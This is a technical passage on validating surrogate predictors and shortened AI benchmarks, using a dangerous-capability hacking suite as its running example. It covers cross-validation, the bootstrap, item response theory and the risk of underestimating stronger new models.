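Engineers often convert the squared error into the predictivity coefficient, which compares the surrogate with a predictor that gives every item the average score:

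$$Q^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_j (Y_j-\hat Y_j)^2}{\sum_j (Y_j-\bar Y)^2}$$

A $Q^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the surrogate predicts no better than the average would. According to *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process* (2018), engineers often accept a surrogate with a $Q^2$ above 0.7, but measuring $Q^2$ properly takes more test runs than the surrogate needed for training.

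Small random test sets estimate a surrogate's accuracy poorly. In *Numerical studies of the metamodel fitting and validation processes* (2010), estimates from fewer than 50 random test runs were unreliable for a surrogate with a true $Q^2$ of 0.83. Test runs chosen sequentially according to a design gave a good approximation even when there were few of them. *Model predictivity assessment* (2022) develops other ways to choose test runs, and requires that none of them were used to train or select the surrogate. Most hacking suites lack the coordinates that such designs rely on, so an evaluator would probably have to use a random test set.

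The 0.7 convention works badly for pass-or-fail scores. Model B from the first section has a 50% chance of passing each of 80 tasks and no chance of passing the other 120. A surrogate that predicted these probabilities exactly would have a $Q^2$ of about 0.38, because it cannot predict which of the 80 tasks the model will pass. If each score were the average of ten attempts, the same surrogate would have a $Q^2$ of 0.86. A low $Q^2$ may therefore reflect trial noise rather than a poor surrogate.

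A surrogate that passes the 0.7 mark may not predict the full-suite score accurately either. Suppose the model solves 20 per cent of the tasks, and the surrogate predicts a 100 per cent chance of success on each task the model solves and a 24 per cent chance on each task it fails. The $Q^2$ is 0.71, but the predictions average 39 per cent. On a suite with an alarm threshold of 20 per cent, an error that large in either direction would make the estimate useless.

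### Leaving out one result at a time

Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids the need for a separate test set. The evaluator removes result $i$, refits the surrogate to the remaining results and records the error $\varepsilon_{-i}$ in its prediction of the missing one. After doing this for all $n$ results, the evaluator averages the squared errors:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_{-i}^2$$

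A Gaussian process with fixed settings doesn't even need refitting, because

$$\varepsilon_{-i}=\frac{\big[K^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-m)\big]_i}{\big[K^{-1}\big]_{ii}}$$

In the wing example, this disagrees with the surrogate's own estimate of its uncertainty. The simulator gave drags of 40, 44 and 56 at 0, 2 and 4 degrees. Leaving out each run in turn gives errors of −2.8, −3.9 and 7.3, so the typical error (root mean square) is 5.0. But when the surrogate uses all three runs, the standard deviation of its prediction at 3 degrees is only 1.3.

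Both numbers can be right. At 3 degrees, there is a run 1 degree away on each side. When the engineer removes the run at 2 degrees, the nearest runs to that point are 2 degrees away, and the surrogate's standard deviation there rises to 5.9. When the engineer removes a run at either end, the surrogate has to extrapolate, and its standard deviation is 7.4. The leave-one-out errors are in line with those figures, because each is measured at a point whose own run has been removed.

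Pronzato and Rendas studied how the placement of runs biases ordinary leave-one-out estimates of error. The estimate is too high when runs are well spread out, because removing one leaves its region uncovered. It is too low when runs come in close pairs, because each left-out run can be predicted from its near-copy. It is about right on average only when the runs are a random sample of the inputs that matter.

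Their remedy is to weight the squared leave-one-out errors. They assume that the function behaves like a draw from a Gaussian process with some kernel. From the kernel and the positions of the runs, they calculate how the squared error at any untried input relates to the squared leave-one-out errors, then estimate it with the best weighted sum of those errors. They average these estimates over all inputs to get the final figure.

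If the surrogate is a Gaussian process with the same kernel, the method amounts to scaling the surrogate's average predictive variance up when the leave-one-out errors were larger than the kernel implied, and down when they were smaller. For the wing, the kernel implied a typical leave-one-out error of 6.9 and the actual figure was 5.0, so the method would reduce the variance a little.

The table shows results from two of their experiments, each with 100 runs on a regular grid and simulated functions with a variance of 1. The last row is for a kernel that treats every pair of inputs as unrelated and therefore provides no useful information about the function.

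| Average squared error | Polynomial surrogate | Gaussian process surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary leave-one-out estimate | 3.37 | 0.73 |
| Weighted estimate, uninformative kernel | 0.67 | 0.48 |

The ordinary leave-one-out estimate was about eight times too high for the polynomial and four times too high for the Gaussian process. An estimate of zero error would have been closer in both cases. The weighted estimate was better even with the uninformative kernel, and close to the actual error with a reasonable one. However, in tests with four inputs, a kernel with one badly chosen length scale made the weighted estimate worse than the ordinary one. Pronzato and Rendas suggest treating a weighted estimate that exceeds the ordinary one as a sign of an unsuitable kernel.

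The method is much less reliable for the largest errors. With 40 runs and four input variables, Pronzato and Rendas's estimates of the squared error that only 5 per cent of inputs exceed were far too low, and their estimates of the median were too high. The method smooths the errors, which does little harm to an estimate of the average but hides the few places where the surrogate is badly wrong. Those places may matter most in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because an evaluator would want to know about even one confident prediction that the model will fail a task it can solve.

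Neither version helps if the surrogate is much smoother than the real function and the runs miss the function's variation. All the leave-one-out errors may then be small, and only a separate test set can reveal the problem.

Applying the weighted version to hacking tasks would also require a kernel, a function that measures how similar any two tasks are. The theory covers surrogates whose predictions are weighted sums of the results, which excludes item response theory. It assumes that values are normally distributed, and pass-or-fail scores are not. Evaluators could use the weighted version for success rates averaged over many attempts, but so far the evidence for it comes from simulated functions and engineering examples.

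Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2023), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, proved that in ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of predictors fitted to other samples from the same population, rather than the error of the predictor the analyst has just fitted. An evaluator who happened to draw an unhelpful set of 40 tasks would therefore get an estimate closer to the error from a typical set than to the error from their own. They also showed that the usual confidence intervals from cross-validation can be much too narrow, because the formula does not account for correlation between the errors. The errors are correlated because each result is used to fit the surrogate in some rounds and to test it in another.

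Bates and colleagues' concern is compatible with that of Pronzato and Rendas. Bates and colleagues treat the data as a random sample and consider what would happen with other samples, while Pronzato and Rendas keep the runs fixed and consider what would happen with other functions. Pronzato and Rendas's setting matches that of an engineer who placed the runs on purpose, and an evaluator with a random sample of tasks is closer to the setting of Bates and colleagues.

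### The surrogate's own variance

A Gaussian process also provides an estimate of its own accuracy, with no test runs at all. The estimate can even apply to the full-suite score. If $c_{jk}$ is the surrogate's covariance between its errors on items $j$ and $k$, the variance of the score error is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j\in U}\sum_{k\in U}c_{jk}$$

This includes the correlations that the average squared error leaves out. But those correlations come from the kernel, and the data may provide little evidence about whether the kernel is right.

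In the wing example, the assumed length scale barely changes the prediction but greatly changes its estimated accuracy. With a length scale of 2 degrees, the surrogate predicts a drag of 50.4 at 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.3. With a length scale of 1 degree, it predicts 50.6, with a standard deviation of 5.9, more than four times as large. Three runs are too few to tell which length scale is right. Doubling the assumed standard deviation of the function, $\tau$, would double both of the surrogate's standard deviations without changing either prediction. Pronzato and Rendas point out that predictions from a Gaussian process are known to be robust to the choice of kernel, while the predicted accuracy is not.

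Goel and colleagues found that $\tau^2$ itself predicted the error poorly. That quantity measures how much the function varies, so there is little reason to expect it to measure how well a surrogate has learned that variation.

Item response theory has a similar weakness. Suppose the 200 hacking tasks are equally difficult, with a discrimination of 1, and the target solved 6 of the 40 that ran. If the evaluator treats the estimated ability as exact, the only uncertainty is how the other 160 attempts will turn out, and the full-suite score has a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But the ability is estimated from 40 results, and an error in it shifts all 160 predictions in the same direction. Including that uncertainty raises the standard deviation to about 5 points, the same as for a plain average. The model can't improve on the average when the tasks are equally difficult, so the 2.3-point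 figure is lower only because it ignores the error in the ability estimate.

Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, used a simpler surrogate that makes these assumptions easy to see. They entered a competition to predict whether an AI system would succeed on benchmark items, given at most 31 of its results on other items from the same benchmark. They assumed that a system has a single success rate on each benchmark. Before seeing any results, they set the expected rate, $m$, from public evaluations and gave it the weight of two observations. They used the same AI model's results on other benchmarks where there were enough of them, and an overall average across models otherwise. After $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, the estimated rate and its variance are

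$$\mu=\frac{2m+s}{2+n},\qquad \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n+3}$$

They tested this on 79 pairings of a system with a benchmark, 46 of which had to use the overall average. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities fell from 0.253 with no results to 0.174 with 31 results. Much of the remaining error is unavoidable for a method that gives every item the same probability. For a system that succeeds on 20 per cent of items, the error would be 0.16 even if the method had the success rate exactly right. The 0.174 is therefore weak evidence of how accurately the method estimates a benchmark score.

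The public evaluations contributed almost nothing, despite containing about 17.7 million responses. Starting every system at 50 per cent gave a slightly lower error over the whole range of sample sizes. Ergun and colleagues attribute the method's robustness to the low weight on the starting value, which the target's own results quickly outweigh.

For the 200-task example, with 6 successes in 40 attempts and a starting value of 50 per cent, the formulas give a rate of 16.7 per cent and a standard deviation of 5.7 points. That is a sensible figure if the 40 tasks are a random sample. But the formulas use only the number of attempts and successes, so they would give the same answer if the evaluator had run the 40 shortest tasks. They also estimate the model's success rate on an unlimited supply of similar tasks rather than its score on the full suite. If the evaluator ran all 200 tasks and the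 model solved 30, the standard deviation would still be 2.5 points, even though the evaluator would know the full-suite score exactly.

Ergun and colleagues warn that their uncertainty figures depend on the assumed model, and they did not measure coverage, which is how often the intervals contain the true rate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports coverage for similar intervals. In tests on small evaluations with pass-or-fail scores, the Jeffreys interval was one of two that combined good coverage with a reasonable width. It comes from the same kind of calculation as Ergun and colleagues' intervals, with a starting value of 50 per cent given the weight of one observation. Their intervals would probably also do well on random samples, but this evidence doesn't extend to tasks chosen by an acquisition rule.

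Published intervals for AI benchmarks can refer to different quantities too. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 software tasks with five runs of each, reports separate intervals for the choice of tasks and for variation between runs, two sources of uncertainty that Meta combined. Neither interval describes the error from running only some of the tasks, because nearly every model attempted all 100.

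### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces assumptions about the kernel with resampling. The evaluator draws 40 results at random from the 40 observed ones, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then refits the surrogate, recalculates the full-suite score, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of these scores estimates the standard error.

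This works with any surrogate, including those with no variance formula. It also reflects the uncertainty from fitting, which the item response calculation with a fixed ability leaves out. But it measures variance, not bias. If the surrogate underestimates the target's chances on every task of a kind that never ran, it will do so in all 1,000 repetitions, and the scores will be close together but wrong.

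When successes are rare, the bootstrap can fail completely. If the model failed all 40 tasks, every resample contains only failures, so the plain average is always zero and the bootstrap standard error is zero, even though the model might solve several of the other 160 tasks.

Repeated results cause two further problems. A Gaussian process without trial noise cannot use two copies of the same result, because the matrix $K$ then has no inverse. If the evaluator runs cross-validation on a resample, one copy can help to predict the other, which makes the surrogate look more accurate than it is. In a sequential design, each choice also depends on earlier results, which may partly explain why Berrada and colleagues' nominal 95 per cent intervals for LURE's squared error had 88 per cent coverage.

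With a cross-model predictor, the evaluator also has to decide what to resample. Resampling tasks shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks ran, while resampling source models shows how much it depends on which earlier models were available. With 12 source models, the uncertainty from the choice of models may well be larger, and a bootstrap over tasks would miss it.

### What active selection does to these estimates

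When an acquisition rule chooses the tasks, the leave-one-out error measures the surrogate's error on the kinds of tasks the rule tends to select. If the rule spreads the runs evenly, leave-one-out will tend to overestimate the surrogate's error, as it did on Pronzato and Rendas's grids.

Choosing tasks by Fisher information has the same effect for a different reason. It favours tasks that the model has about an even chance of passing. Even when the predicted probability is correct, the average squared error is 0.25 for a probability of 50 per cent and about 0.05 for a probability of 5 per cent. If the model has an even chance on most of the 40 chosen tasks and is nearly certain to fail most of the other 160, leave-one-out overstates the average squared error on the unrun tasks about fivefold.

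An error in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose again that a rule never runs the 60 tasks that every source model failed, and that the surrogate gives the target a 2 per cent chance of solving each one. The surrogate is about right if the target would solve one of the 60 and badly wrong if it would solve 18. The leave-one-out error is the same in both cases because it depends only on the 40 tasks the rule does run.

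In a sequential design, the evaluator could instead have the surrogate predict each task's result just before running the task, then measure the error. This tests the surrogate on results it has not seen. But the early predictions come from a surrogate with very little data, so the average error tends to overstate the final surrogate's error. The predictions also cover only the tasks that the rule selected.

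If every task had a known, nonzero chance of selection, the evaluator can weight the squared errors by the inverse of those chances, much as LURE weights the scores. This makes the estimated average squared error representative of the whole suite, but a few large weights can make it very unstable. If some tasks had no chance of selection, their errors remain unknown. Pronzato and Rendas's weights also allow for an uneven choice of runs. They don't require random selection, but they assume that the kernel correctly relates errors on the tasks that ran to errors on those that did not. Nobody has data to test that assumption for the 60 unsolved tasks.

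### Choosing the subset with the best score

Developers of shortened benchmarks often compare many subsets of items and keep the one that best predicts the source models' full scores. The chosen subset's cross-validated error is then too low, even if each calculation was correct, because the subset did best partly by chance.

The effect is large when there are few source models. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 subsets of 40 hacking tasks and measures each one's typical score error on 12 source models, predicting each model's score from the other 11. Suppose also that every subset has a true typical error of 4 points and that the measured errors vary independently. The lowest measured error would then be about 1.7 points. It would be about 2.1 with only 100 subsets, and about 3.5 with 1,000 subsets and 300 source models. Real subsets share many tasks, so their measured errors are correlated,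 which would make the effect smaller. But a developer can also try far more than 1,000 subsets, which would make it larger.

The same thing happens when a developer tries several kernels, penalties or types of surrogate and reports the lowest error. Ergun and colleagues compared five weights for their starting value, and the one they submitted had the lowest error. They acknowledge that they repeatedly inspected and tuned their method on the same 79 pairings, and describe those results as exploratory.

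Cross-validation can still be useful for choosing between surrogates when its error estimates are wrong. Pronzato and Rendas used it to pick one of 46 settings for a surrogate of a chemical spill, for each of 100 sets of runs. Ordinary leave-one-out badly overestimated the errors, but the settings it picked had an average squared error of 0.24, as a share of the function's variance, compared with 0.22 for the weighted version's picks and 0.20 for the best possible choices. An estimate that is too high for every setting by a similar factor still ranks them correctly.

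The developer can get an error estimate that the search hasn't biased by setting some source models aside before the search begins and using them once, to test the selected subset. Alternatively, the developer can repeat the entire search inside each round of cross-validation, so that the model being predicted never influences the choice of tasks. This uses the data more fully, but it estimates the error of the search procedure, not of the particular subset that the developer will publish. With 12 source models, setting four aside would leave only eight for choosing the tasks and fitting the surrogate, and the typical error measured on those four would itself be uncertain by about a third.

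## What happens when the new model is unlike the old ones

Setting some source models aside tests a predictor on models it has not seen, but those models come from the same pool as the rest. If the evaluator sets aside four of 12 past models at random, most of the four will have both a weaker and a stronger neighbour among the other eight. Predicting such a model's score is interpolation. Extrapolation is prediction for a target outside the range of the source models, usually because it is stronger than all of them. A target can also be outside the range if it runs in a new harness or solves a different mix of tasks.

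Evaluators of dangerous capabilities mostly need to extrapolate, because they worry most about models that can do what earlier models couldn't. Cross-validation over past models provides little information about this case. If the evaluator leaves out each of 12 past models in turn, the held-out model is stronger than all the others in only one round. Suppose the prediction error is 14 points in that round and 2 points in each of the other 11. The average error is 3 points, but 14 is a better guess of the error for a new model that beats all 12.

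Splitting the models by release date is a stricter test, but it may still be too easy because newer models aren't always stronger. Public leaderboards keep gaining entries that are no better than the old ones. Maia Polo and colleagues' method did well on a split by date, but to test extrapolation in ability, researchers have to split the models by score.

### Eleven methods and two ways to split the models

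Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on 11 methods, using 19 benchmarks that each had full results from at least 84 models. Each method could use a target's results on only 50 items. In the first test, they drew three quarters of the models at random as sources and used the rest as targets. In the second, the sources were the weakest half of the models and the targets were the strongest 30 per cent. They repeated each test 100 times.

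The table shows the average error in the full score, in percentage points, for eight of the methods. It also includes their results with 200 items.

| | Similar targets, 50 items | Similar targets, 200 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, random items | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Ridge regression, random items | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
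| Ridge regression, best of 10,000 random subsets | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Table completion | 3.7 | 2.1 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Anchor items, weighted average | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor items, regression | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When the new model resembled the old ones, the simplest regression did better than most of the more elaborate methods. Even with randomly chosen items, its error was more than a third lower than that of the plain average. Searching 10,000 subsets for the best one reduced the error by only another 0.2 points.

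When the target models were stronger than the source models, that search's error was nearly three times that of the plain average. The search had picked its subset by cross-validation on the source models, so an evaluator would have seen a reassuringly low error estimate from the weak models even though the predictions for the strong ones were useless.

AIPW, which corrects its predictions with the target's own results, was the only method with a lower average error than the plain average in the second test. Its error was lower on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but the improvement was small, at about 13 per cent with 50 items and only about 2 per cent with 200. AIPW gains precision only if its predictions are good, and a target unlike the sources is harder to predict.

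Zhang and colleagues also write that the plain average beats every other method if it gets twice as many items, even when the targets resemble the sources. Their average errors clearly support this for stronger targets, where the plain average of 100 random items had an error of 3.1 points and AIPW with 50 had 4.0. They don't quite support it for similar targets, where the plain average of 100 items had an error of 3.3 points and regression on 50 had 2.9. An evaluator who expects a much stronger model and can afford more tasks would therefore do better to add random tasks than to use a more sophisticated predictor.

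The methods that held up best estimated the level of the score mainly from the target's own results, while the regressions and table completion relied on coefficients learned from weaker models. Cordero Encinar and colleagues' surrogate used the source models only to judge which items were similar, which may also explain why it still beat the plain average when the targets were the ten strongest models.

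### Why more items barely help the regression

For stronger targets, going from 50 to 200 items more than halved the plain average's error but reduced the regression's error only from 13.6 points to 11.1. Extra items make the targets' results more precise, but the regression still puts those results into a formula that is wrong for these targets.

Every source model failed the same 60 of the 200 hacking tasks. Suppose the target would solve 18 of those and 50 of the other 140, so its full-suite score is 34 per cent. Among the source models, the full-suite score depends only on the 140 tasks that at least one of them solved. A regression that had learned this relationship perfectly would predict 50 out of 200, or 25 per cent. Running more tasks would bring the prediction closer to 25 per cent. Even with all 200 results, the regression would still give 25 per cent, although the evaluator could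 get the correct 34 per cent by counting.

The ridge regression penalty is probably another cause. It pulls predictions towards the average of the source models, which matters most for a target model far from that average.

Zhang and colleagues measured the size of the errors but not their direction. The error in the hacking example is an underestimate, and Bowyer and colleagues' predictions were also too low for the strongest models, though too high for the weakest. Underestimates are more dangerous here because they can hide the fact that a model has crossed the alarm threshold.

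### Better predictors and new model families

Bowyer and colleagues improved on the simple regression in ordinary tests. They used kernel ridge regression and chose items whose results were informative about the full score but overlapped little with one another. They then ran the same kind of test as Zhang and colleagues on seven benchmarks, with 30 source models and a tenth of the items. The targets were the strongest 30 per cent of models, and the sources came from either the weakest 70 per cent or the weakest half.

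The table gives each method's typical error in points, then the share of pairs of target models it ranked correctly. The shares come from converting the reported rank correlations.

| | Similar targets | Sources from the weakest 70% | Sources from the weakest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen items, kernel ridge regression | 1.9 (92%) | 8.6 (79%) | 11.4 (76%) |
| gp-IRT | 2.4 (90%) | 4.1 (85%) | 4.3 (87%) |
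| Plain average, random items | 3.5 (88%) | 3.8 (88%) | 3.8 (88%) |
| AIPW | 3.0 (88%) | 3.5 (88%) | 3.6 (88%) |

The method that did best on similar targets again did far worse than random sampling on stronger ones. In the middle column, no band of models separates the sources from the targets, yet the regression's error was still more than twice that of the plain average. Predictions can therefore be inaccurate even when a new model is not much stronger than the old ones.

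The choice of items may have made this worse. The method tends to select items of medium difficulty for the source models, and a much stronger model may pass nearly all of them. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their subsets for models much better or worse than the source models. They designed the method for uses where the old and new models are alike, such as tracking a model during training.

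Another test leaves out a whole family of models, such as every version of Llama, and predicts its members from the other families. When Bowyer and colleagues did this, the error of their regression stayed at about 1.9 points. The error of gp-IRT rose from 2.3 to 2.6 points, and that of the weighted average over anchor items rose from 4.5 to 5.4. So a new developer or design seems to matter much less than a new level of ability. When they left out Llama, the possible sources still included many equally strong models from other developers.

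Helm and colleagues used the same kind of split for the medical and mathematics tests described earlier. Their map of similar answers predicted better than the plain score on 16 medical questions, even though the sources included no model from the target's family. On the mathematics benchmark, where the map had done worse than the plain score, blending it with item response theory nearly closed the gap (4.2 points against 3.9). Such tests can reveal when a predictor works only because the sources include the target's close relatives, but they don't show how well it would work on the strongest model yet.

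### Rankings and scores under a new harness

With agents, the target can also differ from the sources in its harness, and the same AI model can perform very differently in a new harness. Ndzomga tested this on eight agent benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had results from 101 agents in 23 harnesses. About half of those agents were added in the three and a half months after the benchmark's launch in October 2025, and they used 17 harnesses that the first batch had not.

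Ndzomga measured score prediction with $R^2$, which has the same form as the predictivity coefficient $Q^2$ but compares full scores across agents instead of results across items. With the best selection method for each benchmark, $R^2$ was 0.90 when predicting one agent from all the others and 0.65 when predicting all the agents of a harness that none of the source agents had used. The rank correlation fell much less, from 0.95 to 0.92. On a web-navigation benchmark, $R^2$ was below zero for unseen harnesses, so guessing the average score would have been more accurate, but the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

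A surrogate can rank models well and still have a poor $R^2$, because errors that keep the models in order don't affect the ranking. Suppose three agents have full-suite scores of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and the surrogate predicts 5, 10 and 15. The ranking is perfect, but $R^2$ is −0.75. A new harness could cause this kind of error if it helps every agent on the tasks that the evaluator didn't run. Agents in that harness would then share much of the error, so their order would change little.

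However, the new harness may not be the main reason $R^2$ dropped. When Ndzomga held out a random fifth of the agents, $R^2$ was even lower, at 0.54, even though the source and target agents did not differ systematically. Seven of the eight benchmarks had only 13 to 38 agents, so a random fifth is about three to eight agents. With so few, $R^2$ depends heavily on how far apart their scores happen to be. Those seven benchmarks also had only two harnesses each, so holding one out removed a large share of the source agents.

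Rankings can become less accurate when the new models are unlike the old ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that their regression ranked 92 per cent of pairs correctly, but only 76 per cent when the target models were stronger than the source models. The plain average of random items stayed at 88 per cent. Rankings seem to be robust when they come from counting each model's successes on the same tasks, and much less so when they come from weights fitted to weaker models. Ndzomga notes that an unweighted average is enough for ranking agents.

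Robust rankings also depend on which tasks the evaluator keeps. Ndzomga's preferred method keeps tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier agents solved. Keeping the hardest tasks instead reduced the average rank correlation to 0.64, because most agents failed them all. Dropping such tasks makes sense for a leaderboard, but they may be the most important ones in a dangerous-capability suite.

### How large a difference a short test can detect

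A short test's ranking of models can correlate highly with the full test's ranking and still put many models of similar strength in the wrong order. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposed a more direct measure, the minimum detectable ability difference. It is the smallest gap between two models' full scores at which the short test ranks the better model first at least 80 per cent of the time.

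The smallest score gap at which two models can be reliably ordered was calculated for several selection methods, using up to 470 models and as many as 300 of them as sources. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no method could reliably order two models less than 3.5 points apart. On GPQA the smallest reliable gap was 6.5 points. With ten random questions from MMLU, the models had to be at least 20 points apart, compared with 12.5 points for questions chosen as in *tinyBenchmarks*.

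Random selection improved relative to the other methods as the tests grew, and was competitive with them at about 250 questions on the three larger benchmarks. At that size, all the methods could detect differences of 2 points or less. The detectable difference also depends on which models the evaluator wants to compare. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, 51 per cent of pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, too close for any 25-question test to order reliably.

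Because the measure compares models, it is unaffected by errors they share. Yauney and colleagues found that, on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, anchor items estimated individual scores less accurately than random items but could detect smaller differences between models.

The same calculation works for the hacking suite. In the earlier example of two models attempting the same 40 random tasks, the difference between their scores had a standard error of 4.5 points. A model would have to be about 3.8 points better on the full suite to come out ahead 80 per cent of the time. Its full-suite score would have to be roughly 5 points from the 20 per cent alarm threshold for its estimated score to fall on the correct side equally often. Yauney and colleagues split their models at random, so their figures measure interpolation and would probably be worse if the predictor were applied to a much stronger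 model.

### Can a predictor recognise its own bad predictions?

Large errors would matter less if the evaluator knew when to expect them. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* tries to warn of large errors from BenchPress, its method for predicting the missing entries in a table of whole-benchmark scores. The table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23 per cent of the entries filled in.

How accurately a model's hidden scores could be predicted depended on which other scores were available. Errors were larger when no other model in the table had scores that correlated strongly with the target model's, and when the newest third of the models had to be predicted from the oldest third rather than the middle third. Removing other models made by the target's developer had no clear effect, which agrees with the family tests. High-scoring models were easier to predict than low-scoring ones,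 but in that test the table could include other models that were equally strong, and even newer ones.

The paper then trained a small neural network to estimate the error of each prediction from how much several predictors disagreed and how much related data the table contained. BenchPress had a median error of about 4.6 points over all hidden scores, and 1.8 points over the 20 per cent of predictions with the lowest estimated error.

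This is useful for deciding which routine benchmarks to skip. But the network learned about errors from hidden entries in the same table, so it too was tested mainly by interpolation. Disagreement between predictors is also a poor warning if they all make the same error. For example, several regressions that give no weight to the 60 unsolved hacking tasks could agree closely and all be 9 points too low. The paper acknowledges that BenchPress cannot reliably predict scores for a model with no close neighbour in the table.

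A separate test predicted the scores of 27 new models, using only models released before each one. The median error was 9.2 points when BenchPress was given one of the new model's scores, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. However, the median includes the scores BenchPress was given, counted as errors of zero. For a model with 25 known scores, ten of which BenchPress was given, the median is therefore the third-smallest of the 15 real errors. Part of the improvement comes from these added zeros, and the 2.6-point median is a poor guide to the error of a typical prediction.

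Language models that forecast scores from what they already know about AI systems have a similar weakness. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a system's name, some public facts and a few sample questions, and asked it to predict the system's accuracy. On seven benchmarks older than the model's training data cutoff, the forecasts explained 50 to 89 per cent of the true differences between systems. On eight newer benchmarks, without sample questions, the forecasts ranked pairs of systems correctly only about 2 percentage points more often than sorting by release date did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

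The effect was clearer with an older forecaster. For systems from before its cutoff, GPT-4.1 ordered 21 percentage points more pairs correctly than release dates did, but for later systems it ordered 4 points fewer. For systems newer than Opus's cutoff, published scores on other benchmarks were the best predictor, ordering 83 per cent of pairs correctly. An evaluator with a truly new model will usually learn more from a few of its results than from a forecast based on its name.

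### Doubts about item response theory

Item response theory lost less accuracy than the regressions when the targets were stronger, probably in part because it can give a target a higher ability than any source model had. But the result is only as reliable as the estimated item difficulties and discriminations. Examiners developed the methods for estimating these using human test-takers.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examines how item response theory performs on AI benchmarks. Exams for people usually have many test-takers and a modest number of questions, while AI benchmarks tend to have fewer test-takers and far more items. The models' abilities may also be lopsided or fall into separate clusters.

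The assumed distribution of abilities can matter for a strong target. Before seeing any results, evaluators commonly assume, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did, that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the target's true ability is 3, and the evaluator runs 40 tasks that all have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. The target will solve about 38 of them, which under the assumed distribution gives an estimated ability of about 2.2. The predicted chance of success on an unrun task with difficulty 3 is then 30 per cent instead of the true 50. The 40 easy tasks provide too little information about such a strong model to outweigh the assumption.

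A separate problem is that, with few source models, some items seem highly discriminating by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues selected the 25 most discriminating items from two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, then estimated their discriminations again on new splits of the models. On average, the items kept only 28 per cent of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38 per cent on HarmBench. Adding assumptions that discouraged extreme values raised these figures to 68 and 76 per cent. The study used 192 models, so an evaluator with 12 should expect chance to distort the estimates much more. Because the new splits were random, even the improved figures don't show whether the items would separate models stronger than any of the 192.

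### How quickly source models go out of date

Ndzomga saw the selected Terminal-Bench tasks become less useful within three and a half months as new agents arrived. A sudden jump in capability can make them obsolete faster than gradual progress does.

In an extreme case, the old results could be almost useless for predicting a new model's score. Suppose the best score on a set of very hard mathematics problems is about 5 per cent, and a year later a new model solves all of them. A ridge regression fitted to the early results would give no weight to any problem that no early model had solved, as happened with the 60 hacking tasks. If the early models together had solved a tenth of the problems, the regression would predict the same score for a model that solved only that tenth as for the new model that solved them all.

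Scores on most suites probably don't rise this fast. But dangerous-capability evaluations exist partly to catch sudden jumps, and a method that works only when progress is gradual can't be relied on to catch them.

### Newer sources, similarity checks and rankings

An obvious response is to keep replacing the source models with newer ones. The test of older and newer sources in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* supports this, and Ndzomga suggests refitting the weights after every five to ten new agents. The evaluator can still save attempts by running all 200 hacking tasks on every fourth model and only 40 on each of the other three, which takes 320 attempts for four models instead of 800.

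Using newer source models reduces the gap but may not close it, because the next model may still be stronger than all of them. When Bowyer and colleagues drew source models from the weakest 70 per cent instead of the weakest half, their regression's error fell from 11.4 points to 8.6, still far above the plain average's 3.8. Ndzomga recommends running the full evaluation after a large jump in capability, but the evaluator has to notice the jump first.

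Another response is to check how similar the target is to the sources before trusting a prediction. Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity of two models as

$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which both models succeed or both fail, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share to expect if their successes were unrelated. They averaged this over all the source models. Targets with lower similarity tended to have larger errors under almost every method, including AIPW. The plain average was the exception because it doesn't use the source models.

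A large gap in ability limits this similarity even when the stronger model solves every task the weaker one does. Suppose a source solves 10 per cent of the tasks, and the target solves those and a further 20 per cent of the tasks. They agree on 80 per cent of tasks, and would agree on 66 per cent by chance, so the similarity is 0.41. If the target solved 60 per cent of the tasks, including all those the source solves, the similarity would be 0.14.

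Zhang and colleagues calculated similarity from the targets' full results, which the evaluator doesn't have. With a random sample of 40 tasks, the first of those two similarities would have a standard error of about 0.17, so the check could detect only large differences. A more direct check is whether the target solves any of the 60 tasks that every source model failed. If the sample contains 12 of them, a target that would solve 18 of the 60 has less than a 1 per cent chance of failing all 12, but one that would solve only three has about a 50 per cent chance. A single success shows that the target can do something new, but 12 failures don't rule out a small advance.

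Evaluators could also use the short test only to rank models, not to predict their scores. Ndzomga argues that this is the better use of agent benchmarks, because their tasks aren't a representative sample and their scores depend on the harness as well as the AI model. A ranking can still provide some information about the new model's score if it includes a model that the evaluator has already tested in full. If that model scored 18 per cent on the full suite and the new one leads it by about 9 points (two standard errors) on the same 40 random tasks, the new one's full-suite score is probably above 18 per cent.

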